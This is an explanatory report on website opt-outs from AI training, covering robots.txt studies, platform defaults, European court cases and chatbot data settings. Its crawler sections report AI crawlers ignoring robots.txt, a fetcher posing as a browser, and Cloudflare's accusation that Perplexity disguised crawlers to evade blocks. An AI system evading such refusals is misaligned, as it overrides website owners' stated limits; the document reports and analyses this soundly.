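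Suppose an industry has 50 equal firms. Voluntary measures would cost each firm £2 million, and a new law would cost each £10 million. If all 50 firms act, the chance of the law falls by 30 percentage points, which saves each firm £3 million on average, more than the measures cost. But if each firm contributes equally to that reduction, one firm acting alone lowers the chance by only 0.6 points, which saves it £60,000 on average. Each firm would therefore rather let the others adopt the measures.

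A very large firm, however, can gain by acting alone. If its behaviour lowers the chance of a law by 25 percentage points, it saves an expected £2.5 million, more than the measures cost. This may be one reason big chemical companies such as DuPont supported Responsible Care. A general threat against the industry is too weak to persuade smaller firms, so someone has to be able to penalise them individually.

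American nuclear power companies had such a system. Their industry body assessed members' plants and twice passed its findings to the federal nuclear regulator, which could make its own inspection and in one case ordered a shutdown. The political scientist Joseph Rees credited the industry body with greatly reducing the risk of accidents and called the regulator a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". The nuclear and chemical industries aren't directly comparable, because the nuclear industry had fewer companies and less competition between them. But nuclear operators had a much more immediate reason to worry about a bad assessment than chemical companies did.

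Trade associations struggle to impose penalties themselves, partly because competition law often restricts how firms can punish a competitor for breaking a collective agreement. King and Lenox therefore suggest that "informed outsiders", such as a regulator or an independent certifier, may have to impose them. King later reached a similar conclusion about self-regulation in general. According to the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, effective programmes discipline their members through pressure from campaign groups or the threat of government regulation, and the more successful ones often have third parties check compliance.

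The chemical industry eventually moved in this direction. In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), an industry representative answered the criticism by saying a modernised management system had replaced the old codes. The industry had also added a mandatory security programme with third-party verification.

Outsiders also need data to judge whether a voluntary scheme works. King and Lenox could compare the programme's members with non-members only because American law required every large chemical plant to report its emissions. They found that members were not improving faster, and they warn that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many other industries.

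## Who opts websites out of AI training?

Anyone can read a public website's robots.txt file, so outsiders can count objections to AI training without a law that makes companies report them. Very few sites in the EU include an objection. Objections are more common on Czech and Slovak sites, and a single shop platform wrote many of them.

### The legal rule and the signal

Under Article 4 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive, companies may mine a website unless the rightholder objects. The AI Act requires model providers to identify these objections as well as respect them.

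Most owners who object do so in robots.txt. Two lines are enough to ask one crawler to stay away from a whole site, in this case OpenAI's GPTBot:

```
User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /
```

An owner who uses this method has to know each crawler's name and add new ones as they appear. Content Signals, which Cloudflare introduced in 2025, name the use instead of the crawler. Shoptet writes this line for its customers:

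```
Content-Signal: search=yes, ai-train=no
```

The signal applies whichever company runs the crawler.

The EU has not settled which signals count as opting out. According to Lawenda, the European Commission opened a consultation in December 2025 on ways to reserve rights, but had published no list of accepted ones by October 2026. That month, Creative Commons' *Key Issues* (2026) criticized the lack of an agreed standard and proposed an EU registry of opt-outs. A registry could let owners object once instead of many times, though they would still have to know about it and sign up.

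Many opt-outs cover only some AI companies. Among sites that block AI crawlers by name, the share that name only one company's crawlers ranges from 20 percent in Poland to 42 percent in Slovakia. Other developers can treat these sites as open to them. The Amsterdam court that found a partial block insufficient might not accept such an opt-out even against the company whose crawlers are blocked.

### What 3.4 million sites declare

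In October 2026 Lawenda crawled every Polish, Czech, Slovak, Hungarian and German domain on lists taken from Common Crawl, an archive that is the main source of web data for AI training. Of the 3,445,751 sites that responded, 45,837, or 1.3 percent, were opted out of AI training. The share ranged from 0.70 percent of German sites to 3.82 percent of Czech ones.

The count includes sites that block a known AI crawler from all their pages, use a Content Signal against training, or object in another recognised way. It excludes files that block every crawler, because they don't mention AI. Including them would raise the range only slightly, to between 1.19 and 4.03 percent. In a separate sample, Lawenda estimated that less than 0.1 percent of sites in each of the five countries objected in their terms of service.

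To find out who had written each objection, Lawenda compared the files with the templates that platforms and hosting companies use. Vendor defaults, the settings a company applies unless the customer changes them, produced 78 percent of the objections on the Czech list, 71 percent on the Slovak list, and 15 to 20 percent on the other three. Lawenda calls this "delegated consent" because an intermediary chose the setting and the website owner did not change it.

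In a check of the files that matched no vendor's template and looked individually written, 43 percent still appeared to come from software. The share of sites whose owners wrote an objection themselves is therefore probably well under 1 percent in each country.

The vendors' settings differ in what happens when a customer does nothing:

| Vendor | If the owner does nothing | Share of the vendor's sites with an objection |
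|---|---|---|
| IdoSell, a Polish shop platform | The site blocks AI crawlers | 95.2% |
| Shoptet, in its three main markets | The site refuses AI training | 60.3% to 67.0% |
| Cloudflare's managed robots.txt | The service adds no objection | 0.32% to 2.09% |
| Squarespace, a website builder | The site makes no objection | 0.19% |

The pattern resembles the Afghan payroll experiment, where far more employees saved when saving was the default. But website owners were not randomly assigned to vendors, so a Polish merchant on IdoSell may differ from a photographer on Squarespace in many ways, including how much they worry about AI training.

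The Cloudflare figure may understate how many customers restrict AI crawlers. Cloudflare can also block these crawlers within its own network, which leaves no trace in the files that Lawenda collected. Some customers may have chosen that stronger protection and seen no reason to switch on the managed file as well.

### The Shoptet release

Shoptet provides a better test because it changed the setting for existing shops. Of 25 shops checked in archived copies, 23 lacked the objection when captured between 7 and 18 August 2026 but had it when captured again between 4 and 17 September. Lawenda concludes that Shoptet introduced it in a single release. When a trial shop opened in November, the refusal of AI training was already selected.

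By October, 60.3 percent of Czech, 62.4 percent of Slovak and 67.0 percent of Hungarian Shoptet shops carried the objection. About 1 percent had a line that permitted every use, and the rest had no Content Signal.

These figures don't establish that six in ten owners kept the default and almost four in ten rejected it. Shoptet writes the line only when the setting has a value, so an owner could have removed it by choosing "not set". But it would be surprising if more than a third of owners had found the page and done this within three months, when so few Squarespace customers change a comparable setting. Shoptet may instead have left some existing shops without the new default.

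If so, owners were less likely to change the default than the 60 percent figure suggests. For every 60 Czech shops that refused training, only about one had chosen to allow it. Shoptet's records could show how many owners opened the settings page and what they changed there.

One company's decision accounts for most of the objecting sites on the Czech and Slovak lists. Without this source, the share of objecting sites would fall from 3.82 to 0.84 percent on the Czech list and from 2.94 to 0.88 percent on the Slovak list, close to the rates the other countries would have without their own largest sources of objections.

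Lawenda also compared the countries with a statistical model. Czech sites objected 3.24 percentage points more often than German ones, but the gap shrank to 0.33 points after he accounted for the platform each site used. Platform differences also explained 84 percent of the gap between Slovakia and Germany. They explained little of the gap between Poland and Germany, since more Polish objections came from individual files and Cloudflare's optional setting. The Polish list also drew on more sources than the others, which probably raised the Polish objection rate.

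These are associations, and the method probably overstates them. Lawenda identified each shop's platform from other parts of the robots.txt file that contains the objection. If a Shoptet customer replaces the whole file with her own, Lawenda counts her shop as having no platform. The comparison therefore omits some of the owners who did the most to change the default.

### Sites missing from the lists

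Common Crawl's crawler, CCBot, obeys robots.txt. A site that blocks CCBot rarely enters the archive, so a list of sites taken from the archive leaves out many that object.

Slovakia publishes all its registered domains, so Lawenda could compare them with the Common Crawl list. He drew 10,000 at random and found that 7,787 had a working site. Of these sites, 4.30 percent carried an objection to AI training, compared with 2.94 percent on the Common Crawl list, so the list understated the rate by about a third.

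Shoptet also looks less dominant in the random sample, where vendor defaults accounted for 30 percent of the objections, not 71 percent, and individual files accounted for 47 percent. One reason for the difference is that Cloudflare's managed file blocks CCBot. Of the 47 sampled sites that used this file, 46 were missing from the list.

One platform therefore writes three quarters of Slovak sites' objections in Common Crawl, but not on the Slovak web as a whole. The Czech figure may be too high for the same reason, but no comparable sample exists to check it. The conclusion that few sites object still holds, since even in the random sample more than 95 percent made no objection.

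### Popular sites, artists and everyone else

Owners of popular websites opt out far more often than other owners. Lawenda used Tranco, a ranking of the world's most visited sites, and found that ranked sites were 3.6 to 13 times as likely to be opted out as unranked sites in the same country. Of the 131 German sites in the global top 10,000, 31.3 percent were opted out.

Longpre and colleagues had already found this gap in *Consent in Crisis* (2024), the first large audit of training data, which examined the sites behind three collections of text used to train AI models. As Lawenda reports, they found restrictive robots.txt rules on 26.5 percent of the 2,000 sites that supplied the most text, but on only 3.4 percent of a random sample. According to *terms.txt* (2026), a proposal for a new web protocol, restrictions covered almost none of the text in these collections in April 2023. A year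 later, they covered more than 5 percent of it, and more than a quarter of the text from the best-maintained sites.

Those figures are now dated, but they measured shares of text as well as shares of sites, which helps explain why a low opt-out rate can matter to developers. A newspaper with a million articles counts as one site, just like a shop with twenty product pages. A study by Fletcher, which Lawenda cites, found that 48 percent of the top news sites in ten countries blocked OpenAI's crawlers by the end of 2023.

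Opt-outs can also change which views remain available for training. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues, also cited by Lawenda, found that 60 percent of reputable news sites with a robots.txt file blocked at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1 percent of misinformation sites. The sites' popularity did not fully explain the difference.

Large publishers have lawyers and technical staff, and they can hope to sell AI companies a licence to the archives they withhold. The owner of a ceramics shop has no such prospect and might welcome being mentioned by a chatbot. The low opt-out rate among small sites may therefore partly reflect a deliberate wish to stay visible.

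Artists often have a stronger reason to object but less control over the robots.txt file. In *Somesite I Used to Crawl* (2025), Liu and colleagues surveyed artists to study whether creators know about crawler controls and can use them. Lawenda cites their finding that platform features such as Squarespace's blocking option matter to creators. An illustrator whose portfolio is on a hosted service can change only what the service allows, and Hutiri and colleagues point out that rightholders cannot always influence robots.txt at all. If her pictures also appear on a client's shop site, the shop's robots.txt file determines the signal for those copies.

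Nobody has yet asked a representative group of Shoptet or IdoSell customers whether they know about the setting. A survey could distinguish owners who agree with the objection from those who have never seen it, which is impossible from the files alone.

### What does opting out cost?

Changing a setting to opt out may take a few minutes, but losing visitors can be a bigger drawback. Some companies use the same crawler for several purposes, such as search and AI training, so a website that blocks it to avoid training may also disappear from search results. According to *terms.txt*, these mixed-use crawlers made more than a third of the crawler requests whose purpose Cloudflare could classify.

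Suppose the ceramics shop gets 40 of its 100 monthly orders through a search engine whose only crawler also gathers training data. If the owner blocked the crawler to keep her product descriptions out of a model, she would risk losing those 40 orders. She would probably let the crawler in even if she strongly disliked AI training.

An objection's effect on a website's visibility depends on whether it covers only AI training. Shoptet's line does, so it should reduce a shop's visibility very little if crawler operators respect the distinction. On the Polish, Hungarian and German lists, only 45 to 75 percent of objections were limited to training. The rest also covered AI search tools or assistants that might have sent customers.

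Publishers who block crawlers to keep out AI companies also shut out archivists and researchers. Common Crawl, for example, gathers pages for research and archiving as well as AI training. Longpre and colleagues warned that robots.txt can't distinguish commercial training from these other uses.

### Separating search from AI in Britain and the EU

Google is the hardest case because few sites can do without its search engine. It already offered Google-Extended, a worldwide control over some AI training, according to PPC Land's *UK regulator forces Google to give publishers AI opt out rights today*. But Google also uses pages collected for search in AI Overviews, the generated summaries above the ordinary links. Publishers complained that readers who got their answer from these summaries no longer visited the original site.

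On 3 June 2026 Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) ordered Google to let publishers keep their content out of these features. The order also covers fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model for particular tasks. The CMA's first proposal did not cover fine-tuning for search features, and many publishers objected that Google could then use their pages for fine-tuning even after they had refused to let it use them for answers.

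The CMA's *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026) defines a publisher as anyone who makes content available on the web, which includes small shops. Within search, Google must let publishers withhold a single page or a whole section of a site. It may not lower a site's ranking, or present the site differently in ordinary results, because its owner has used these controls. The CMA considered making Google separate its crawlers but chose the controls instead.

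Google has nine months to comply, until early March 2027. It announced an opt-out on the day of the order and plans to offer it worldwide, according to Reuters' *EU antitrust regulators quiz publishers on Google's AI search opt-out* (2026). In July, EU regulators investigating Google's use of publishers' content sent publishers a questionnaire asking whether they would use the opt-out and what would influence their decision. The investigation was still open when Reuters reported this in September.

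The British order makes it easier to opt out of AI Overviews, but a site whose owner does nothing is still included. If the low use of optional settings elsewhere is any guide, large publishers will use the new controls the most, and small sites mostly won't use them.

A publisher that opts out may lose readers even without a ranking penalty. If one newspaper withdraws from AI Overviews, Google can still summarise the same news from a competitor and put the summary above the newspaper's link. Some respondents told the CMA that publishers might feel they had to appear in the summaries because they are so prominent. Each publisher might do better if all of them withdrew, even if withdrawing alone would hurt it.

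The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, may give news publishers another remedy. According to the court's summary, Advocate General Szpunar's advice in the *Like Company* case also covers chatbots that retrieve articles to answer questions. In his view, a chatbot does not infringe the publisher's right merely by reporting an article's facts. It may infringe that right if it reuses the article's wording so recognisably that readers no longer need the original, or if it gets past an effective barrier such as a paywall. The right belongs to press publishers, so it wouldn't help the ceramics shop.

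Schrepel (2026), in *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*, objects that the advice depends on publishers being able to bargain with Google, and no competition authority has found that they can. The CMA's order, which aims partly to improve publishers' weak bargaining position, supports his objection, because a legal right to refuse is of little use to publishers that can't afford to use it.

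### Is a platform's default the owner's own objection?

Article 4 of the EU Copyright Directive requires the rightholder to make the reservation. When Shoptet adds a line to thousands of shops' robots.txt files, it is unclear whether the shops' owners have reserved anything. Advertisers cited a similar uncertainty to justify ignoring Do Not Track, but the AI Act obliges model providers to respect a valid reservation, so whether Shoptet's line counts as one has legal consequences.

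The closest ruling comes from Hamburg. LAION, a German non-profit association, built a dataset of nearly six billion pairs of image links and descriptions for AI training. In 2021 it downloaded a picture by the photographer Kneschke from an agency's website to check that the picture matched its description. Kneschke sued for copyright infringement. The agency's terms prohibited visitors from using "automated programs, applets, bots or the like", according to CMS's *Vervielfältigung eines Fotos für Erstellung eines KI-Trainingsdatensatzes zulässig*.

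A lower court rejected Kneschke's claim in 2024 because LAION could rely on the exception for scientific research, though the court thought the agency's objection was probably valid. In December 2025 the Higher Regional Court of Hamburg held that the objection was not valid, because a sentence in ordinary language did not count as machine-readable in 2021, according to Bird & Bird's *Higher Regional Court Hamburg Confirms AI Training was Permitted (Kneschke v. LAION)*. The general mining exception therefore protected LAION too.

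Lawenda reports that the appeal court also attributed the agency's reservation to the photographer, because the agency was acting as his licensee under a contract. A reservation made by someone other than the author can therefore count as the author's own, at least in some circumstances.

Shoptet's position differs from the agency's because the photographer had licensed his picture to the agency, while a shop platform supplies software and usually has no role in selling rights to its customers' photographs. In Shoptet's favour, a crawler can process its line much more easily than the agency's sentence. The shop owner can also change the setting, and a court might treat her leaving it in place as approval. That argument is weakest for an owner who has never heard of the setting, because the directive requires an express reservation.

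Some shop owners don't hold the rights to all the content on their websites. A shop that sells branded shoes, for example, may use the manufacturer's pictures. Its owner could approve of Shoptet's default and still have no authority to reserve the manufacturer's rights.

A German collecting society, which licenses music on behalf of songwriters and publishers, dealt with this problem by contract. In May 2022 it amended its standard agreement so that it could reserve rightholders' text and data mining rights on their behalf, according to a Munich regional court judgment (LG München I, 2025). It later required businesses that license its music for online use to declare a reservation too. A shop platform could put a similar clause in its terms, although few shop owners would probably read it.

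Courts also disagree about the form an objection must take. Wolters Kluwer's *LAION Round 2* contrasts the Amsterdam ruling, which required an objection that automated systems can detect and process, with a Danish decision of October 2025. The Danish court held that a ban on scraping in a website's published data policy could be enough. A developer that trains on sites from several countries could therefore respect every objection that meets the Dutch standard and still miss one that a Danish court would accept.

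Germany's Federal Court of Justice heard the photographer's appeal on 3 September 2026. According to Unternehmen-Heute's *Datensatz für KI-Training*, the presiding judge confirmed that downloading the picture was an act of copying and said the court must refer any open questions of European law to the EU's highest court. The decision is due on 17 December, according to the German news site Zeitgeistish's *Fotos für KI-Training* (2026). The judges could uphold the ruling on the research exception alone, which would leave the status of the agency's objection unresolved.

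*Like Company* also may not settle whether a platform can object on its customers' behalf, because the Hungarian court didn't ask about that. Its questions concern whether training involves copying, whether the mining exception covers training, and what a chatbot may do with news articles.

Until a court decides whether vendor defaults are valid opt-outs, a cautious developer has good reason to obey them. It loses some product descriptions by doing so, but avoids the risk of infringing the copyright of thousands of shops. This trade-off changes if many large platforms adopt the same default, because the developer would then lose much more material.

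Lawenda describes how platforms can keep a default and tell owners about it, ask each owner during registration, or set no default. Keeping a default would protect the most sites, while asking owners would provide the best evidence that an objection is their own. But a question at registration would miss every shop that is already open, so Shoptet would have to ask its existing customers separately, perhaps the next time they logged in. With no default, most owners would probably never object.

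## Do opt-outs keep work out of AI models?

Suppose the owner of the ceramics shop photographs a blue teapot, puts the picture on her site, and adds two lines to robots.txt asking OpenAI's GPTBot not to crawl the site. The picture can still end up in an AI model. Other crawlers may collect it because her file doesn't name them or because they ignore it. Someone may have copied it to another site, or a company may have collected it before she objected.

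### Crawlers that the file does not name

An owner who refuses crawlers by name has to keep her list up to date. *Putting GenAI on Notice* (2025) points out that she can't block a crawler she has never heard of unless she blocks them all. For a shop, that would mean also blocking the search engines that bring customers. In *The insurmountable problems with generative AI opt-outs* (2024), Newton-Rex, a composer who campaigns for licensed AI training, argues that even an owner with plenty of staff would need time to spot each new crawler.

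The most serious omission is probably CCBot, which gathers pages for Common Crawl. OpenAI or any other developer could keep its own crawler away from the shop and still find the shop's pages in that archive, along with the addresses of its pictures. Lawenda found that among sites that block AI crawlers by name, the share also blocking CCBot ranged from 18 percent in Hungary to 53 percent in Poland.

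A Content Signal against training applies to every developer, but it doesn't restrict crawling. Common Crawl can still archive a page that carries the signal, so developers that train on the archive have to check for the signal themselves.

### Crawlers that do not read or obey the file

In *Somesite I Used To Crawl*, Liu, Luo and colleagues used two small websites to test whether AI crawlers obey robots.txt. One site's file disallowed all crawlers, and the other's disallowed AI crawlers by name. Nine AI crawlers visited unprompted between September 2024 and March 2025, and seven obeyed the file, including GPTBot, Anthropic's ClaudeBot and CCBot. Bytespider, which belongs to TikTok's owner ByteDance, read the file and collected pages anyway. ChatGPT-User, which normally fetches pages to answer a ChatGPT user's question, visited once without reading the file.

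The best-known training crawlers mostly followed the file's instructions. But the researchers could count only crawlers they recognised from a declared name and a familiar network address. A crawler posing as an ordinary browser would have looked like a human visitor, so the true compliance rate may be lower.

A 2025 study by Kim and co-authors, cited in *Fetch, Read, Reuse* (Chen, Canini and colleagues, 2026), found that scrapers complied less as a file's instructions became stricter, and that AI search crawlers rarely checked the file at all. The first finding is discouraging for owners who want to opt out, because a refusal covering a whole site is about as strict as an instruction can be. Hutiri and colleagues cite another finding from the same study, that malicious bots sometimes pose as crawlers that face fewer restrictions. Some of the non-compliance in a site's records may therefore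 come from impostors.

Assistants that fetch pages to answer users' questions obey opt-outs less reliably than training crawlers do. In November 2024, Liu and colleagues prompted assistants to visit their test sites. The built-in crawlers from ChatGPT and Meta read robots.txt and stayed away. Of 23 crawlers that other companies ran for apps in ChatGPT's store, only one obeyed the file, and 20 never requested it.

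ChatGPT's own assistant appears to have changed since then. Between September and November 2026, Chen and colleagues asked models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI about pages on two sites the researchers ran, and logged every request. Anthropic's fetcher had read robots.txt within the previous hour for 99.9 percent of its page requests. The researchers saw no request for robots.txt from OpenAI's fetcher and could attribute none to xAI's, which presented itself as an ordinary browser and used more than a thousand networks. The test sites allowed every crawler, so no fetcher overrode a refusal, but a fetcher that never reads robots.txt has no obvious way to obey one.

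OpenAI says that robots.txt rules "may not apply" to these visits because a person starts them. This reasoning has some merit, since nobody expects a browser to check robots.txt when its user opens a page. But Chen and colleagues found that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI also used pages fetched for one account to answer questions from another, which makes a visit less like one person's browsing.

Fetching a page to answer a question about the teapot is different from training on the teapot's picture. But Liu and colleagues point out that the page could still end up in training data if the company later trains on its users' conversations.

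### Cloudflare's accusation against Perplexity

In August 2025 Cloudflare accused Perplexity, which runs an AI answer engine, of disguising its crawlers to get around websites' refusals. Corral, Singhal and colleagues reported in *Perplexity is using stealth, undeclared crawlers to evade website no-crawl directives* that Perplexity first visited sites under its own name and, when blocked, appeared to change its declared identity and network and try again.

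According to sysdesign-wiki's 2025 summary of the post, the disguised crawler identified itself as Chrome on a Mac. Cloudflare counted 3 to 6 million such requests a day across tens of thousands of domains, compared with 20 to 25 million under Perplexity's declared names. Cloudflare then removed Perplexity from its list of verified bots.

Perplexity denied the accusation, saying that Cloudflare had mistaken another company's automated browsing for Perplexity's and that its assistant fetched pages only when a user's question required them. The second point resembles OpenAI's argument about ChatGPT-User. It might be a reason to ignore robots.txt, but not a reason for an assistant to hide its name from a site that had blocked it. Whether Perplexity hid its name depends on who sent the disguised requests.

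Both companies had a commercial interest in the dispute, since Cloudflare sells protection against unwanted crawlers and Perplexity needs access to web pages. An outsider could test the claim by adapting the method of Chen and colleagues, who put a different secret code on each test page and asked a model to report it. If a site blocked Perplexity by name and Perplexity's answer still contained the code, Perplexity must have obtained the page in some other way. The site's log would show which visitor had collected the page, even if another company had supplied the browser.

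### Asking crawlers to leave and blocking them

Websites can use robots.txt to request that crawlers not collect a page, or use a network block to avoid sending it to them. Liu and colleagues found that about 14 percent of the 10,000 most popular websites blocked two of Anthropic's crawlers in October 2024. Only 35 of those 1,433 sites also restricted the crawlers by name in robots.txt, so counting the robots.txt files that name them would have missed nearly all of the sites that blocked them.

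Blocking works against a crawler such as Bytespider, which identifies itself but ignores robots.txt, but is much less reliable against one that pretends to be a browser. Chen and colleagues checked 100 of xAI's requests by hand and found that only 38 came from hosting companies, so blocking data centres would have missed most of them. Blocking the networks the other requests came from might also turn away customers.

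Blocking can't replace robots.txt for crawlers that serve both search and AI training. Google and Apple let owners refuse training by naming Google-Extended or Applebot-Extended in that file. No crawler uses either name, so a network block has nothing to stop. Each company still collects the teapot picture for its search engine, and the owner has to trust it not to use the picture for training.

Crawlers can also be blocked by default at the network level. According to *terms.txt*, Cloudflare announced that it would block training crawlers on pages with advertising unless the owner opted out, for domains joining from 15 September 2026. This default would not protect a ceramics shop whose website carries no advertising.

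Opting out can reduce a site's traffic even when crawlers obey. PPC Land reports research from Rutgers and Wharton in which news publishers lost roughly 7 percent of their weekly traffic within six weeks of blocking AI crawlers through robots.txt. That result may not apply to small shops, which depend on different kinds of visitors.

### Copies on other sites

Even if every crawler respected the shop's file, crawlers could still collect the teapot picture from a customer's blog, a craft magazine's site or social media pages. Newton-Rex argues that opt-outs can't cover these downstream copies, since the shop owner can't edit the magazine's robots.txt. The photographer Kneschke had a similar problem in his case against LAION, which had downloaded his picture from an agency's website.

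The owner could instead put her objection in the picture's metadata, the information stored inside an image file. But websites often remove it, as X does with some metadata when users upload pictures. Plain text can't carry metadata, so this method wouldn't protect her product descriptions.

Newton-Rex also considers a central directory of works whose owners have objected, with software that scans training datasets for matches. He rejects it because the software would miss altered versions, such as a screenshot of an article or a new recording of a song, but it might still recognise an unaltered copy of the teapot picture. He calls reliably opting out a work itself "impossible", which is fair if the aim is complete protection but too strong if partial protection is worth having.

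Some copies never pass through a website. According to Newton-Rex, Meta has confirmed that it may train on data from its camera-equipped smart glasses. If a visitor wearing them looks at a print of the photograph on the shop's wall, the print has no robots.txt file or metadata for the glasses to check.

### Datasets and models that already exist

An objection may also come too late, depending partly on how a dataset stores the picture. LAION's dataset contains links to images, so a developer who uses it has to download them from the original sites. The download fails if the owner has blocked the developer's crawler or taken the picture down by then. Liu and colleagues describe a file called ai.txt, which software is meant to read when it downloads an image, so an owner can refuse even after a dataset has listed the link. None of these measures affect a developer that saved the picture earlier.

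Stating a refusal on a web page doesn't guarantee that the work will be left out either. Hutiri and colleagues cite research that found hundreds of millions of items with copyright or do-not-scrape notices in CommonPool, a large dataset of images and text. That total doesn't show how many owners had opted out, because a copyright notice doesn't always include an objection to AI training.

Changing robots.txt doesn't affect a model that a company has already trained. Newton-Rex gives the example of GPT-4, which finished training in August 2022, came out in March 2023 and was still available in November 2024. If its training data included the teapot picture, an objection made in September 2022, six months before the release, would still have had no effect on the model in November 2024. A company can withdraw a model that it runs itself, but it can't recall one whose weights people have downloaded.

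The picture can also influence later models indirectly, because developers train new models on synthetic data generated by existing ones. A developer could delete the photograph from its files and still train on images of teapots generated by a model that had learned from it. Hutiri and colleagues warn that after two or three generations nobody can trace the original rightholders. A single picture probably has little influence by then, but all the pictures whose owners objected may together affect the model a great deal.

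Newton-Rex wrote in 2024 that no opt-out scheme had required companies, when it was introduced, to retrain their models from scratch without the excluded works. Most opt-outs therefore apply only to future training.

### Owners who miss the chance

Newton-Rex's other main objection is that most people never use their right to opt out. When the music library AudioSparx let its members opt out of a training deal with Stability AI, 10 percent did. But in a poll of 4,274 songwriters, composers and publishers in Australia and New Zealand, 95 percent said AI companies must ask permission before using copyright works. He attributes such gaps mainly to people not knowing they can opt out. At the teaching platform Udemy, for example, many instructors heard about an opt-out only after it had closed.

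The AudioSparx comparison is weak because the two groups were different people, and some AudioSparx members may have been happy with the deal. Liu and colleagues provide better evidence. Of the 203 professional artists they surveyed, 59 percent had never heard of robots.txt. After an explanation, 75 percent said they would like to disallow AI crawlers. Yet when the researchers examined the websites of 293 artists who used Squarespace, only 17 percent had switched on its one-click setting for doing so. These were also different groups, but both consisted of artists.

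### Can better standards help?

The technology industry defends signals such as robots.txt as the most practical option. *Copyright & AI*, published by the Disruptive Competition Project, a technology trade association's policy site, argues that robots.txt is mature and works at the scale of the web, and that requiring companies to read several competing signals would raise their costs. It opposes putting objections in image metadata because anyone can alter the metadata, websites routinely remove it, and it becomes outdated when the copyright is transferred.

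Newton-Rex makes nearly the same criticism of metadata, but he concludes that companies should have to ask permission first, while the industry wants them to rely on robots.txt and improve it through international standards. The industry's argument about cost is convincing. But a better robots.txt would still cover only the site that publishes it, so the owner of the teapot picture still couldn't control copies on other sites.

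The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards, has an AI Preferences group that is writing a common vocabulary to let sites refuse AI training while allowing search. The group is also writing a method for attaching these preferences to robots.txt or to the response a server sends with each page. As of September 2026, both documents were still drafts, with the vocabulary at revision 07 and the attachment method at revision 05, according to *terms.txt*.

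With an agreed vocabulary, the shop owner wouldn't have to keep a list of crawlers, and it would be harder for a developer to claim it misunderstood her. But the group's charter excludes enforcement and authentication, so its standard won't stop a crawler that ignores the preference or uses a false name.

A separate IETF group is working on the problem of crawlers that give false names. Under its Web Bot Auth proposal, which the group adopted as a working document on 1 September 2026, a crawler signs each request with a cryptographic key that its operator has published. A site could then check who is asking, admit signed crawlers it trusts and challenge the rest. But as *terms.txt* points out, signing a stated purpose proves who stated it without proving that it is true. No web protocol can control whether someone trains on a page once it has left the site.

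The European Commission has also been slow to compile a list of accepted signals. According to the Disruptive Competition Project, the Commission delayed its second workshop after participants disagreed at the first in June 2026. The Project also complains that the Commission excluded technology trade associations. One candidate for the list is TDMRep, a protocol designed specifically for reserving text and data mining rights. Lawenda found TDMRep files with an objection on only 1 to 173 domains in each of the five countries he studied. Official recognition might encourage more sites to adopt TDMRep, but a developer that checked only for it now would miss almost every objection.

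### What would a higher opt-out rate change?

How much a higher opt-out rate protects a work depends on how many copies there are. Suppose the teapot picture is on the shop's site and four others, and a developer has a 30 percent chance of collecting each unprotected copy, independently of the rest.

| Who objects | Share of objections honoured | Chance that the developer collects at least one copy |
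|---|---|---|
| Nobody | – | 83% |
| Only the shop | All | 76% |
| The shop, and each other site with a 50% chance | All | 48% |
| The shop, and each other site with a 50% chance | Half | 69% |

The owner's objection lowers the risk by only 7 percentage points, because the other four copies remain available. Objections by other sites lower it by another 28 points. A platform default such as Shoptet's can therefore protect people who aren't its customers, since it covers pictures of theirs that its customers have copied. But if developers honour only half of the objections, most of the benefit disappears.

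If the picture existed only on the shop's site, the owner's objection would reduce the risk from 30 percent to zero, provided the developer obeyed it. Opt-outs therefore work best for new material that its owner publishes in one place. They do much less for a photograph that has been online for years, because other people have had time to copy it and companies to train on it.

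## What happens to chatbot users' data when training is the default?

Most major chatbots train on consumers' conversations by default, according to *Rogue AI agents leaked ChatGPT users' images* (Barrett, 2026). A conversation is usually stored only on the servers of the company that runs the chatbot, so an opt-out should protect it better than it protects a photograph that other websites have copied. But the company that has to honour the opt-out also sets the default, designs the settings page and gains from the data.

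### The current settings

| Assistant | If an adult consumer changes nothing | How to opt out | Does the opt-out cover earlier conversations? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | OpenAI may train on conversations | Settings, Data controls, then "Improve the model for everyone" | No, only new ones |
| Claude | Anthropic may train on conversations once the user has accepted a preselected "yes" | Settings, Privacy, then "Help improve our AI models" | Yes, but only for training that has not yet started |
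| Gemini | Google may train on conversations | Settings & help, Activity, then turn off "Keep Activity" | No, though users can delete most old chats |
| Copilot | Microsoft may train on conversations, except in six countries | Profile, Privacy, then one switch for conversations and another for voice | No, only future ones |
| Grok app and website | xAI may train on conversations | Settings, the data page, then "Improve the model" | No, only new ones |
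| Meta AI | Meta may train on conversations and public posts | An objection form in the EU and UK; American users have no such form | Yes, for future development of Meta's models |

Most of these switches take less than a minute to change once found, but they don't cover all data. If a ChatGPT user opts out and later gives an answer a thumbs up, OpenAI may train on the entire conversation, according to OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT*. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has a separate setting for the files and other context it works with. If Anthropic's safety filters flag a conversation, the company may still use it to improve its internal safety models, according to *How do I change my model improvement privacy settings?* The Copilot setting doesn't stop Microsoft from using conversations for advertising or general product improvements.

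Gemini users lose the most when they opt out of training. Google says that when a user turns off Keep Activity, new chats no longer appear in her history and Gemini disconnects from Gmail, Google Drive, Maps, Photos, YouTube and several other services. Someone who relies on Gemini to search her email has to choose between that feature and keeping her chats out of training. She can start a temporary chat, which Google doesn't train on, but she has to remember to do this each time.

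It is technically possible to let users opt out of training without losing other features. Copilot users can opt out and keep a personalised assistant. ChatGPT's training opt-out switch once turned off chat history too. OpenAI had a separate page where users could refuse training and keep their history, but Beebom reported that OpenAI didn't promote the page anywhere in ChatGPT. The ordinary switch now leaves chat history on.

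Google doesn't train on recordings from Gemini Live, its voice and video mode, unless the user opts in, but it trains on the transcripts unless the user opts out. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* says that in Europe the company relies on consent for the recordings and on "legitimate interests" for ordinary chats. The legal ground largely determines the default. Under European data protection law, a company can use personal data without consent if it has a legitimate interest that the individual's rights don't outweigh, but the individual may object.

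One person may also need several opt-outs for the same assistant. Someone who uses Grok in its own app and on X has to change two settings, and the one on X also covers public posts. As in the delay model, several small opt-outs are easier to put off than a single one. In some regions outside the EU and UK, people who use Grok without logging in can't opt out, according to xAI (2025). Microsoft, by contrast, doesn't train on conversations with people who haven't signed in.

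### Business customers start outside

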